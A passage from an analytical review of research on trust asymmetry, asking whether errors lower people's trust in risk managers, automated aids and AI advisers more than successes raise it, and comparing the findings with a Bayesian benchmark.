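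### When a success is the better evidence

Skowronski and Carlston, psychologists who studied impressions in the 1980s, proposed an account that can predict asymmetries in either direction. They argued that an act affects an impression to the extent that it is diagnostic, meaning that it helps tell one sort of person from another. Immoral acts are diagnostic because both moral and immoral people do good things, but mainly immoral people do bad ones. For ability, brilliant acts are more diagnostic than stupid ones, because clever people sometimes do stupid things but stupid people hardly ever do anything brilliant.

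Their experiments supported both predictions. Dishonest acts affected people's impressions more than honest ones, and intelligent acts more than stupid ones. According to Baumeister and colleagues, participants in the 1987 experiments estimated how likely the person was to behave in a certain way in future, which is close to a measure of trust. If people judged an AI system purely by its ability, we would expect an asymmetry ratio below 1 based on these results.

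Task difficulty can explain why the ratio might still be above 1. Suppose a user doesn't know whether an adviser is strong or weak, and sees it answer one question. The figures below are invented.

| Question | Strong adviser is right | Weak adviser is right | A right answer multiplies the odds of "strong" by | A wrong answer divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 10 |
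| Hard | 60% | 5% | 12 | 2.4 |

An error on the easy question is much better evidence than a success, because both advisers would usually answer correctly. A user who asks an AI system routine questions therefore has good reason to react strongly to a mistake. On the hard question, a success is better evidence because the weak adviser would almost never manage it, so a user who asks the system to solve a problem no one else has solved should be more impressed by a success than disappointed by a failure. A psychologist who averaged the two users' reactions might find no asymmetry.

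Later work also found a difference between ability and character. Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, repeated Rothbart and Park's exercise with warmth and competence traits. Negative information had a strong advantage for warmth, but a smaller one, or none, for competence. Ziegler, McCaughey and Fiedler (2026), in *Flexible diagnosticity in person impression formation*, found that people's judgements followed a likelihood-based measure of diagnosticity, which is the reasoning behind the table.

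Dependability may belong with character in this respect, even though it describes performance. In *Keeping up impressions*, Kammrath, Ames and Scholer followed college roommates' impressions of each other over time and also ran laboratory studies. A small amount of contrary evidence damaged a good impression of someone's agreeableness, conscientiousness or emotional stability, while good impressions of extraversion and openness held up much better. A conscientious person is supposed to do the job properly every time, so one lapse counts against them, but an outgoing person can spend a quiet evening at home without changing anyone's opinion. People who expect a machine to work every time may judge it the way they judge a person's conscientiousness.

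*The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a review of research on Slovic's principle, reports that Earle, Siegrist and others distinguish social trust, which rests on shared values, from confidence, which rests on standards of performance. They expect social trust to survive bad news and confidence to be fragile. The fragility of confidence seems to contradict the finding that good performances count for more than bad ones in judgements of ability. The conflict is smaller if the effect depends on the standard. Under a standard such as "never releases radiation", success adds no confidence and failure removes a lot, while the reverse is true of "can solve very hard problems".

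Researchers still dispute whether any negativity bias remains once diagnosticity is accounted for. Baumeister and colleagues think it does. They cite a 1992 experiment by Martijn and colleagues in which participants formed overall impressions of people with mixed traits, such as corrupt and clever. Bad traits lowered the impression more than a simple average would predict, whether they concerned morality or ability. In a British Psychological Society interview, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the four reviewers said that no genuine exception had turned up since 2001 in which good was stronger "if all else is equal". That condition is hard to meet, because an accident and an uneventful day are not equal as evidence, and neither are a stupid remark and a brilliant one. Researchers can't use a general principle about equal events to work out how much of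 the difference between two unequal ones is bias.

### Single events and general policies

White and Eiser used the idea of diagnosticity to look more closely at Slovic's items. Some items described single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, while others described general policies, such as careful selection and training of employees. A policy covers many occasions, so they expected people to learn more about the managers from a policy than from a single event, and to change their trust more, whether the news was good or bad.

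They were right only about good news. In Slovic's data, good policies raised trust more than good events did, but bad events lowered it more than bad policies did. Slovic had not designed his items for this comparison, so White and Eiser ran a second study with new items that separated events from policies more clearly. Eiser and White report the averages for the nuclear industry in both studies, and the ratios are calculated from those averages.

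| Data | Type of news | Rise after good news | Fall after bad news | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's survey (−7 to +7) | Events | 2.50 | 5.10 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's survey (−7 to +7) | Policies | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.2 |
| Second study (−3 to +3) | Events | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| Second study (−3 to +3) | Policies | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.0 |

In both studies, a single bad event lowered trust about twice as much as a single good event raised it. The second study found no such asymmetry for policies, mainly because a good event raised trust only about half as much as a good policy, while a bad event lowered it almost as much as a bad policy.

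Eiser and White suggest that Slovic's point about visibility explains this, since bad events are sharply defined while good events and policies of both kinds are vaguer. This is not fully convincing, because the questionnaire also described the good events in plain words. Another possibility is that people infer a policy from a bad event. A manager who hides one leak is probably willing to hide others, but a manager who reports one leak may only have expected someone to find out. People would then learn nearly as much about the managers from one bad act as from a bad policy, but much less from a good act than from a good policy.

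A wrong answer from an AI system is a single event, while a published accuracy rate is more like a policy. If the pattern carries over to machines, a developer might raise trust more by publishing reliable figures on overall accuracy than by highlighting individual correct answers. Eiser and White similarly advise policymakers to describe good policies rather than publicise particular successes.

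### Prior beliefs

Slovic asked about an industry that many people already disliked, so his participants may have reacted more strongly to the bad news because it matched their beliefs rather than because it was bad. This would be confirmatory bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits existing beliefs. When most participants dislike a hazard, confirmatory bias and negativity bias predict the same result. To separate the two, researchers need participants who think well of the industry.

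In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) ran one survey on nuclear power and another on the food supply, and compared people who trusted the industry with people who did not. Those who distrusted it reported less trust after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, distrustful participants also judged bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting participants did.

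The Bayesian benchmark implies roughly the reverse for a simple record of successes and errors, where someone with low expectations should learn more from a success. But this pattern may still be rational, because news reaches people through a source, and someone who thinks the nuclear industry is dishonest has some reason to doubt a report that its records are in order. The same doubt makes less sense for someone who has checked an AI system's answer and found it correct. Confirmatory bias might therefore be weaker when users see a machine's performance for themselves, though they can still attribute a success to luck.

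In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) used Britain's debate over genetically modified food to test the principle among people with a wider range of views. They surveyed 396 people and, like Slovic, found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones overall. When they divided participants by attitude, they found that people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events in line with those views, as confirmatory bias predicts. Among people in the middle, negative events still had the greater effect.

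That result is the best evidence in these surveys for something beyond confirmatory bias, because undecided people have no strong attitude for the bad news to confirm. But it does not isolate a negativity bias, since negative information may be more informative to undecided people, as Poortinga and Pidgeon suggest. A person can have no firm opinion about genetic modification and still expect regulators to do their job properly most of the time, so bad news may tell them more than good news.

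In their second study, White and Eiser attributed the same kinds of news to either nuclear power or pharmaceutical companies, which participants viewed more favourably. Bad news had the greater effect on trust for nuclear power, but for pharmaceuticals, good news raised trust by more than bad news lowered it. Eiser and White describe a similar finding about food additives from a 2003 study by White, Pahl and colleagues. Negative messages about food colourings had more effect than positive ones only among participants who already disliked colourings, and for vitamins, which people generally like, positive messages tended to have the larger effect.

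White and Eiser explain the pharmaceutical result differently in their two papers. In 2005, they treated the industries as examples of high and low risk and took the results as support for diagnosticity. In 2006, they presented the same comparison as evidence of confirmatory bias. Nuclear power differs from pharmaceuticals in both risk and popularity, so comparing the two industries can't show which difference matters. Poortinga and Pidgeon's comparison is better on this point because all their participants judged the same technology, although opponents probably also thought it riskier.

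A favourable attitude to the pharmaceutical industry did not remove the asymmetry for specific events, as negative events still had a stronger effect than positive ones. The overall result reversed because good policies raised trust in the industry more than bad policies lowered it. The result for events matters more than the overall reversal for understanding a user's reaction to one wrong answer, because specific events most resemble an observed error.

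Attitudes formed during a study can also affect how participants respond to later information. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, asked 393 student nurses to respond to descriptions of how managers communicated about risks at work. A lack of communication reduced trust more than open communication raised it, which repeats Slovic's result in a new setting. When the students then received further information about risks, bad news lowered trust among those who already had little of it, and good news raised trust only among those who already had a lot. The effects on what the students said they would do were similar but weaker.

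If users of AI systems behave in the same way, an error in the first few trials might keep later successes from raising their trust, while the same error after a long good record might do little harm. The perfect automation schema suggests instead that the later error would do great harm, because a user who thinks a machine is infallible has the most trust to lose when it first makes a mistake.

The replications therefore partly support Slovic's principle. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* similarly concludes that asymmetry appears only under certain conditions.

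### Errors that raise trust

Not every error lowers trust, even in the nuclear industry. Eiser and White describe an experiment they ran on four outcomes of a manager's decision about danger: correctly detecting a danger (a hit), overlooking one (a miss), reacting to one that isn't there (a false alarm) and correctly judging that there is none (an all clear). Participants read about each outcome twice, once with managers who were open about what had happened and once with managers who were not, and rated the effect on their trust from −3 to +3.

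Correct decisions changed trust by an average of −0.19 and incorrect ones by −0.39, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Openness mattered more, with averages of +0.22 for open managers and −0.80 for secretive ones. Surprisingly, an open false alarm, in which managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of a faulty warning system, raised trust more than an open hit did. Trust fell sharply only after a miss that the managers had concealed. It fell much less when managers publicly admitted that they had been wrong to ignore signs of corrosion before a toxic release.

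In this experiment, participants were judging the managers' motives as well as their accuracy. A false alarm is a mistake, but it shows that the managers would rather lose a day's production than risk their neighbours' health. It is unclear whether a machine can earn the same credit, since a user may see a detector's false alarm only as poor calibration. Even managers might not keep that credit. Participants read about single incidents, and Eiser and White mention the boy who cried wolf as a reason to expect less tolerance of repeated false alarms.

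The experiment shows why a researcher who counts errors without separating them by type may get an asymmetry ratio that depends on the mix of types. A study with mostly concealed misses would produce a high ratio, and one with many open false alarms might show that errors raise trust.

### Imagined news and experienced errors

Nearly all of these results come from people predicting how they would react to hypothetical events, and those predictions may be wrong. A participant who reads that employees were drunk at a nuclear plant may tick 7 because that seems the proper response, regardless of how they would feel if they read it in a newspaper. People may exaggerate their reactions to bad news more than their reactions to good news, in which case the survey would overstate the asymmetry.

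Eiser and two colleagues were able to check this against a real disaster, because they had sent out a survey on attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown modestly, both to new plants and to an existing one about 16 kilometres away, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. The small size of the shift is stronger evidence than this correlation, because everyone's support could have fallen by the same large amount without changing the order of opinions. However, the survey measured support for nuclear power in Britain, and the accident happened in a Soviet plant under different management, so it is not a direct test of how far trust falls when one's own local plant fails.

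To look for the asymmetry in people's own experience, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues asked 53 students how often they had changed their minds about whether other people had particular traits, using 133 of Rothbart and Park's 150 words. The students reported changing favourable impressions more often than unfavourable ones, partly because people form more favourable impressions to begin with and so have more of them to change. The study relies on memory and does not show how much one bad act changed an opinion.

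Experience also provides a run of ordinary successes, which a list of news items can't. Slovic's participants judged each event as if it were the only one. A person who has used a machine for months has seen hundreds of correct results, most of them too dull to remember, and has formed expectations from them before seeing the first error. The questionnaire can measure how far people imagine their trust would fall from a fixed starting point, but not whether that experience makes the fall smaller or larger, or how many further successes it would take to undo it.

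Finally, the students had no decision to make, so the survey measured trust and not reliance. They could say that their trust had collapsed without having to act on it, for example by moving house.

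## A simulated pasteurisation plant and the first automation experiments

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. They could control each of the three by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. According to Yang and colleagues, participants completed ten practice trials and fifty experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust in the plant on a ten-point scale after every trial.

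A pump failed to respond accurately to its setting on trial 26 and again on trial 40. The faults ranged from about 15% to 35%, so a pump set to 14 would run at roughly 9 or 19 with the largest fault. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after the faults.

Some of the drops may have been responses to several errors rather than one. Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a plant of this kind and describes the faults in the first as "transient and continuous". An operator facing a continuous fault sees the pump fail on trial after trial, so a low rating at the end reflects several errors.

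### What the trust equation implies

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted it for fighter pilots and give its coefficients. Multiplied out, it reads:

trust now = 0.570 × trust before − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before

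"Before" means on the previous trial. Performance is a percentage of the best the system can do. Fault is 0 when the pump works and otherwise a severity code from 1 (a 15% fault) to 4 (a 35% fault). One step up in severity lowers trust as much as a 12-point fall in performance does. An operator would therefore lose some trust in a faulty pump even if production did not fall.

The equation has no separate rule for successes. If performance stays at 80 and nothing goes wrong, trust settles at 9.1, and each trial closes 43% of the gap between the current rating and that level. The effect of a success therefore depends on how much trust the operator already has. With performance at 80 throughout and no fault on the previous trial, the equation gives these changes:

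| Trust before the trial | Change if the pump works | Change after a 35% fault | Ratio of fall to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | +1.8 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 7 | +0.9 | −2.1 | 2.3 |
| 9 | +0.05 | −2.9 | 60 |

A success changes trust more than a fault does when trust is low, but a fault changes it about sixty times as much as a success when trust is high. Before the first fault, operators had completed at least 25 trials without one, so their trust had probably levelled off and further successes could raise it only slightly. The timing of the faults could therefore explain the slow rises and sharp drops, even if operators were not especially sensitive to errors.

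Trust also recovers quickly in the equation. A single 35% fault lowers trust from 9.1 to 6.2, and one normal trial brings it back to 8.6, so the first success after the fault raises trust nearly as much as the fault lowered it. If the fault continues, trust falls over the next few trials and settles at about 5.0, roughly the middle of the scale. A real fault would probably also reduce performance, which would make both falls larger.

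These figures are only a rough guide. When performance stays above about 88, the equation gives trust ratings above the top of the scale. It is also based on people who had seen very few faults, so it can't show how they would react to a pump that failed every few minutes. Moray told Raeth and Reising that including events from more than one trial back did not improve the fit. To apply the equation to combat, Raeth and Reising added their own assumptions about danger and about how long pilots remember past failures. They ran the new model on an imaginary mission, so their trust curves are predictions rather than ratings from pilots.

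### When operators switched to manual control

In Lee's second experiment, a model that combined operators' trust, their confidence in controlling the plant by hand and their individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the three automatic controllers. This supports the idea that people compare the machine with themselves before deciding whether to use it. In the fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. An error can therefore change how much evidence a person collects afterwards. Someone who watches a pump closely after a fault will notice later successes that a trusting operator would miss, but will also catch small errors.

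Reliance may also fall faster than it recovers, for reasons other than trust. Victor Riley, who studied pilots' use of automation, suggested to Raeth and Reising that a pilot who can do a task by hand will switch the automation off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers. The pilot loses little by waiting, because the automation mainly saves effort. Waiting would then be a reasonable precaution, even if trust had already recovered.

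### Two feedback loops

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tracked participants' trust using AutoCAMS, a simulation in which people handle several tasks at once. Yang and colleagues report that participants experienced about twenty successes and one or two failures, and rated their trust five times. Trust again fell sharply after the failures. Manzey and colleagues concluded that people adjust trust through two feedback loops, a positive one triggered by successes and a negative one triggered by failures.

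Five ratings are too few to show the effect of each outcome. Ratings were about four outcomes apart on average, so a rating taken after a failure could also reflect the successes around it. The delta rule produces a rise after successes and a fall after failures with a single learning rate, so this pattern does not require two loops.

### Bad or merely surprising

Failures were rare in both experiments. Lee and Moray introduced faults on two of fifty trials, and participants in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues saw one or two failures among about twenty successes. An error was therefore both negative and unexpected, and neither experiment can show which of the two made trust fall.

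Surprise alone could explain a large asymmetry. If someone's expectations matched the system's record, the Bayesian benchmark ratio would be 24 with two failures in fifty trials, and between 10 and 20 in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. The participants' actual expectations are unknown. The first failure may also have taught them that the machine could fail, which no later failure could teach them.

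Testing people with a machine that usually fails would distinguish between the two explanations. Its successes would be surprising, so they should change trust more than its errors do if people react mainly to surprise, and less if people react mainly to bad news. Yang and colleagues used a less extreme version of this test in their memory experiment by making errors more common. Other researchers have varied a system's reliability over a long session.

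### Three experiments with changing reliability

In an experiment published in the journal *Human Factors* in 2024, Rittenberg and colleagues had people judge whether pictures made of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. An automated aid recommended an answer on each of 300 trials. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, increasing by ten percentage points every fifty trials. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 every ten trials.

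According to the summary in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), trust fell in both groups. When the aid started perfect, trust rose slightly over the first fifty trials and then declined, with a delay, as errors accumulated. When the aid started at 50% reliability, trust kept declining even as the aid became perfect. Rittenberg and colleagues then tried an aid that began at 70% reliability and reached 100% in the fourth block of fifty trials. Trust in this aid rose over those 200 trials and then levelled off.

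The trust ratings reflect reactions to suspected errors, which may not have been the real ones, so they don't establish that a bad start does permanent damage. Nobody told participants whether the aid's recommendations were correct, and the colours were so evenly balanced (51% to 49%) that people often couldn't tell for themselves. During the first fifty trials, participants with the 70% reliable aid trusted it less than participants with the 50% reliable aid trusted theirs.

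Holland, Perry and Neyedli repeated the experiment with 80 participants, who now gave their own answer before seeing the aid's recommendation. This time, trust did not change detectably in either group, but reliance did follow the aid's reliability. When the aid disagreed with a participant's first answer, the rate of switching rose by about two percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about three as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant on its own, so the slightly steeper fall is not evidence of an asymmetry.

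In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 people the correct answer after every trial, so participants could see each of the aid's errors. Trust still did not follow reliability. Both groups saw about 75 errors in 300 trials, but in opposite orders. The group that started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout the session, even though it ended up wrong half the time. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because trust was also flat in the 2024 repeat, which gave no feedback.

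These results rule out a large, fixed asymmetry in this task. If every success had added one point and every error had removed eight, as in the opening example, the fifty trials at 50% reliability would have lowered trust by 175 points on a 100-point scale. People must have reacted less to each error, or more to each success, as errors became common. They may react more strongly to outcomes they don't expect, or they may have stopped paying attention to the aid. Ratings taken every ten trials are too infrequent to distinguish these explanations.

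### AI advice that got worse for a while

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether trust would recover after a bad period. Across four experiments, 131 participants sorted images into two categories with advice from a supposed AI. The researchers had generated the advice themselves. Some participants sorted abstract shapes, and others decided whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated.

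The session had nine blocks of 24 trials. The advice had a 90% chance of being correct in the first three blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% in blocks 4, 5 and 6, and 90% again in the last three. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after blocks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The expected error counts and running accuracy below follow from these percentages.

| Rating | Advice since the previous rating | Expected errors | Correct so far | Reported trust |
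|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 trials at 90% | 5 | 90% | First rating |
| 2 | 24 at 90%, 24 at 75% | 8 | 86% | No clear change |
| 3 | 24 at 60%, 24 at 45% | 23 | 75% | Lower |
| 4 | 48 at 90% | 5 | 79% | No clear recovery |
| 5 | 24 at 90% | 2 | 80% | No clear recovery |

Trust fell only after errors became frequent, and it had not clearly recovered after 72 trials of good advice. Peters and Scharlau connect the lack of recovery with Slovic's trust asymmetry principle. But someone who kept a tally of right and wrong advice would also have ended at 80%, down from 90% at the start, so the incomplete recovery is not good evidence that participants gave errors extra weight.

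The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the main change. The results, discussion and conclusion report that trust fell during the bad period, but the abstract reports an increase, and the published coefficient is positive, which would normally mean an increase too. Peters and Scharlau have put their data online, so readers can check the direction before building on this result.

Reliance seems to have recovered even though trust did not. Participants' accuracy with the advice and their reported use of it both returned to their earlier levels in the last three blocks. Over the whole session, they accepted correct advice 86% of the time and incorrect advice 45% of the time, so they could often spot a bad recommendation. People who can reject individual errors have less reason to stop using an adviser they no longer fully trust.

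The experiment can't show how people reacted to the first error, because they had already received about five pieces of wrong advice before they were asked about their trust. Peters and Scharlau suggest that these early errors may have weakened the effect of the later ones. The grouping of the errors may also have mattered. Peters and Scharlau cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that consecutive errors damaged trust more than the same number spread out. This larger loss of trust would be sensible if several errors in a row suggest that a system has broken.

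One comparison comes close to separating the effect of surprise from the effect of bad news. Before the session, Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI performed well but could make mistakes, and urged half of them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Both groups then received equally poor advice in the middle blocks. Distrust, which participants rated separately from trust, rose less in the cautioned group, as would be expected if surprise is part of the reaction to an error. But the difference was small, its 95% interval almost reached zero, and the trust ratings showed no similar effect.

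## A memory test with trust rated after every trial

In the early automation experiments, errors were so rare that surprise alone could have caused a sharp fall in trust. Yang and colleagues showed people many more errors. Their 75 participants each completed forty trials with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, so each person saw between about four and twelve errors. Participants rated their trust after every trial.

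Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which kept the memory test from being too easy. In each trial, they saw one picture from the original set and one similar to a picture in that set, and chose the one they remembered. They then saw which picture the "image recognition algorithm" suggested and could keep their answer or switch. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they marked their trust in the algorithm on a line from 0 to 100. Because there were only two pictures, the feedback on their answer also revealed whether the algorithm had been right.

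The researchers told participants that the aid was imperfect, but not how often it would be wrong. Few participants probably expected a flawless machine at the start, so the experiment may understate how strongly someone with a perfect automation schema would react to an error. Participants could earn a bonus of $1 to $5 for good performance, which gave them a reason to pay attention to the aid.

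### Matching the trials

The participant's first answer, the aid's suggestion and the participant's final answer could each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Two hardly ever occurred, because they required the participant to abandon an answer the aid had just agreed with, and Yang and colleagues left them out.

| First answer | Aid | Final answer | What happened | Average change in trust |
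|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Aid agreed with a wrong answer | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Participant rejected good advice | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Participant followed good advice | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Participant followed bad advice | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Participant rejected bad advice | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | Aid agreed with a right answer | +1.2 |

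Yang and colleagues compared the aid's errors with its successes only across trials in which the participant had done equally well, to separate reactions to the aid from reactions to the result.

When both of the participant's answers were wrong, an error by the aid lowered trust by 4.2 points and a success raised it by 1.6, a ratio of 2.6. When both answers were right, trust fell by 3.7 points after an error and rose by 1.2 after a success, a ratio of 3.1. The effect size (Cohen's d), which is the average difference between a person's fall and their rise divided by the standard deviation of that difference, was 0.66 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. If the differences followed a bell curve, roughly three in four people would have reacted more strongly to errors than to successes.

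The matching does not control for whether the aid agreed with the participant. With only two pictures to choose from, changing whether the aid is right also changes whether it agrees. When both of the participant's answers were wrong, the aid had agreed on the error trials and disagreed on the success trials. When both were right, the reverse was true. If people liked an aid that agreed with them, both changes in trust would be smaller when their answers were wrong and larger when their answers were right. The averages differ slightly in the opposite direction, so a liking for agreement does not explain the asymmetry.

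This is good evidence for the basic asymmetry, but not for or against the machine penalty, because nobody in the experiment received advice from a person.

### The effect of the final result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than how good it was. Yang and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that wrongly tells two patients they have a very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors find and remove growths in time. The other can't afford the test and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but the second patient seems likely to lose more trust in it.

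The memory test showed a mild version of this. When participants started with the right answer and the aid suggested the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the suggestion and by 3.7 if they rejected it (d = 0.36). Yang and colleagues find the difference disconcerting, because the result depended partly on the participant's own choice.

Prior trust might explain some of the difference. Participants chose whether to follow the aid, and they were probably more willing to when they trusted it more, so their trust had further to fall. On the Bayesian benchmark, someone who expects a reliability of 0.9 should lose 29% more after an error than someone who expects 0.7 and has the same amount of evidence. The observed difference was about 35%. But the test compared falls within the same people, so prior trust could be the whole explanation only if their trust was some twenty points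 higher on the trials where they followed the aid than on those where they didn't. That gap seems too large. A researcher could settle the question by randomly choosing whether the aid's suggestion or the participant's first answer counts as final.

The final result made no clear difference to how much trust rose after good advice. Trust rose by 1.9 points when participants followed the advice and by 1.6 when they rejected it, a gap that was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that a self-serving bias hid the effect, because people like to take credit for good results and may have given the aid too little credit for correcting them. A simpler possibility is that participants recognised good advice as good whether or not they had taken it.

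### The effect of the participant's own answer

A contrast effect occurs when people judge something relative to what they have just seen. In this experiment, the aid's suggestion came right after the participant's own attempt. When the suggestion and the final answer were both correct, trust rose by 1.9 points if the participant had first been wrong and by 1.2 if they had first been right (d = 0.53). When both were wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant had first been right and by 4.2 if they had first been wrong, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

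This may be reasonable, though Yang and colleagues call it a bias. A picture that the participant got wrong was probably hard. As in the earlier example of strong and weak advisers, successes count for more on hard questions, while errors count for more on easy ones. The inference works only if pictures that are hard for people are also hard for the algorithm. Participants had no information about whether that was true, but it wasn't foolish to assume so.

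Together, the two effects can more than double the asymmetry ratio. Comparing the fall in trust after participants followed bad advice with the rise after the aid agreed with a right answer gives a ratio of 4.2. Comparing the fall after they rejected bad advice with the rise after they followed good advice gives 1.9. A study that did not record participants' own answers could therefore find quite different ratios for the same aid, depending on how good they were at the task and how often they took the advice.

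### Comparison with the benchmark

Yang and colleagues showed that errors changed trust more than successes did, but they did not test whether the difference was larger than it should have been. The calculation below, which is not theirs, compares their published averages with the benchmark ratio m/(1 − m), where m is the reliability the user expects.

| Aid's reliability | Benchmark ratio for a calibrated user | Average trust after trial 40 | Benchmark ratio if trust is a percentage |
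|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 56.6 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 73.8 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 81.6 | 4.4 |
| All three pooled | 4.0 | 70.7 | 2.4 |

The pooled row shows the average fall divided by the average rise, calculated on the assumption that the three groups were equally large and had equally firm beliefs. Calibrated participants would have had a ratio of about 4, but the measured ratios were lower, at 2.6 and 3.1. A Bayesian who expected the aid to be right 72% to 76% of the time would produce the measured ratios. The asymmetry in this experiment is therefore no larger than rational updating allows, so it isn't evidence of overreaction.

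The last column assumes that participants' final ratings were honest estimates of how often the aid would be right. In that case, they expected too little of it, and the ratio should have been about 2.4, slightly below the measured ratios. So the same averages suggest that people gave errors either too little weight or a little too much, depending on what we assume they expected. Neither assumption is consistent with a large overreaction on average.

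### Reasons for caution

A trust rating is not a probability, and its scale may be uneven. On the single line, average trust was 17 points higher for the 80% aid than for the 70% aid, but only 8 points higher for the 90% aid than for the 80% aid. Two longer trust questionnaires that participants filled in after the last trial showed the opposite pattern, with gaps of about 4 and 11 points on one and 3 and 16 on the other. If a point near the top of the line represents a bigger change in belief than a point in the middle, the benchmark ratio and the measured ratio are not in the same units.

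Trust was also still changing for much of the session, whereas the figures of 2.3, 4 and 9 apply to someone who already knows how reliable the aid is. *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, gives an idea of how long this learning takes. Thirty people used a warning light to help them decide whether drinking glasses were faulty, and rated their trust on every trial. Each person used seven simulated monitors, with accuracies from 30% to 90%, for thirty trials each. Trust already differed between the monitors by the fifth trial, and it did not change significantly between trials 25 and 30. If people learned at a similar speed in the memory test, more than half of the forty trials took place before trust had settled.

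Yu and colleagues also tested monitors that were usually wrong, which few researchers have done. They report that trust came to approximate each monitor's accuracy. For trust in a monitor that is right 30% of the time to settle above the bottom of the scale, each success must raise trust more than twice as much as each error lowers it, because errors are more than twice as common. This is only arithmetic, but it shows that an error doesn't always lower trust more than a success raises it.

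A difficulty remains, because under the benchmark the aid's reliability should affect the ratio of the changes in trust, but in the memory test it had no significant effect on their size. Yang and colleagues therefore pooled the three groups. The changes may still have differed between groups. Compared with the 70% aid, the 90% aid gave people eight more successes and eight fewer errors. Even with the smallest average changes, 1.2 points for a success and 3.7 for an error, the two groups should have ended about 39 points apart. They ended 25 points apart, so either the changes differed or the groups began with quite different levels of trust.

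Drift may explain why the statistical tests missed such a difference. If all three groups had begun at 65 and every error had lowered trust by 4.2 points, the following changes would have been needed to reach the actual final ratings.

| Aid's reliability | Total lost to errors | Net change from 65 | Needed rise per success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50.4 | −8.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 33.6 | +8.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
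| 90% | 16.8 | +16.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

These ratios are much closer together than 2.3, 4 and 9. The rises differ by at most 0.6 points, which is hard to detect with about 25 people per group when individual participants' average rises after a success vary by a point or more. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that participants weren't good Bayesians. The ratios aren't evidence that they were, because the starting level of 65 is a guess and the ratios follow from the arithmetic whatever the participants were thinking. A better test would compare each change in trust with what the participant believed just before it, separately for each aid.

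### Separate weights for successes and failures

Guo and Yang's model offers a way to do this, because it can distinguish a large reaction that follows from high expectations from one that follows from extra sensitivity to errors. With ws and wf again as the weights of a success and a failure, m as current trust (as a fraction) and n as the total tally so far, the changes are:

rise after a success = ws × (1 − m)/(n + ws)

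fall after an error = wf × m/(n + wf)

With equal weights, the ratio of the fall to the rise is m/(1 − m), the same as the benchmark's. With unequal weights and a large tally, the ratio is close to m/(1 − m) multiplied by wf/ws, so wf/ws measures the asymmetry that expectations can't explain. Suppose a user thinks a system is right half the time, with a tally of 100 and the earlier illustrative weights of 20 for a success and 50 for an error. A success raises trust by 8.3 points and an error lowers it by 16.7. The benchmark ratio is 1, so the entire difference comes from overweighting errors.

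The predicted trust ratings depend only on the relative size of the weights, so doubling the two weights and the starting tally would leave every rating unchanged. A weight of 50 therefore does not mean that the user treats one failure as fifty observations.

With the memory test's pooled averages, the large-tally version gives a wf/ws of about 0.7 to 0.8 if participants were calibrated, and about 1.1 to 1.3 if their ratings were percentages. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value for someone with no extra sensitivity to errors.

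Guo and Yang fitted the model to trust ratings from a harder task. The 39 participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, and could see only one task's display at a time. The drones' threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated the weights of successes and failures and the starting tally of each. They chart the distribution of the weights but give no averages, so it is unclear how much more weight failures had. In the related model of trust in a tile-moving robot, failures had about 1.2 times the weight of successes.

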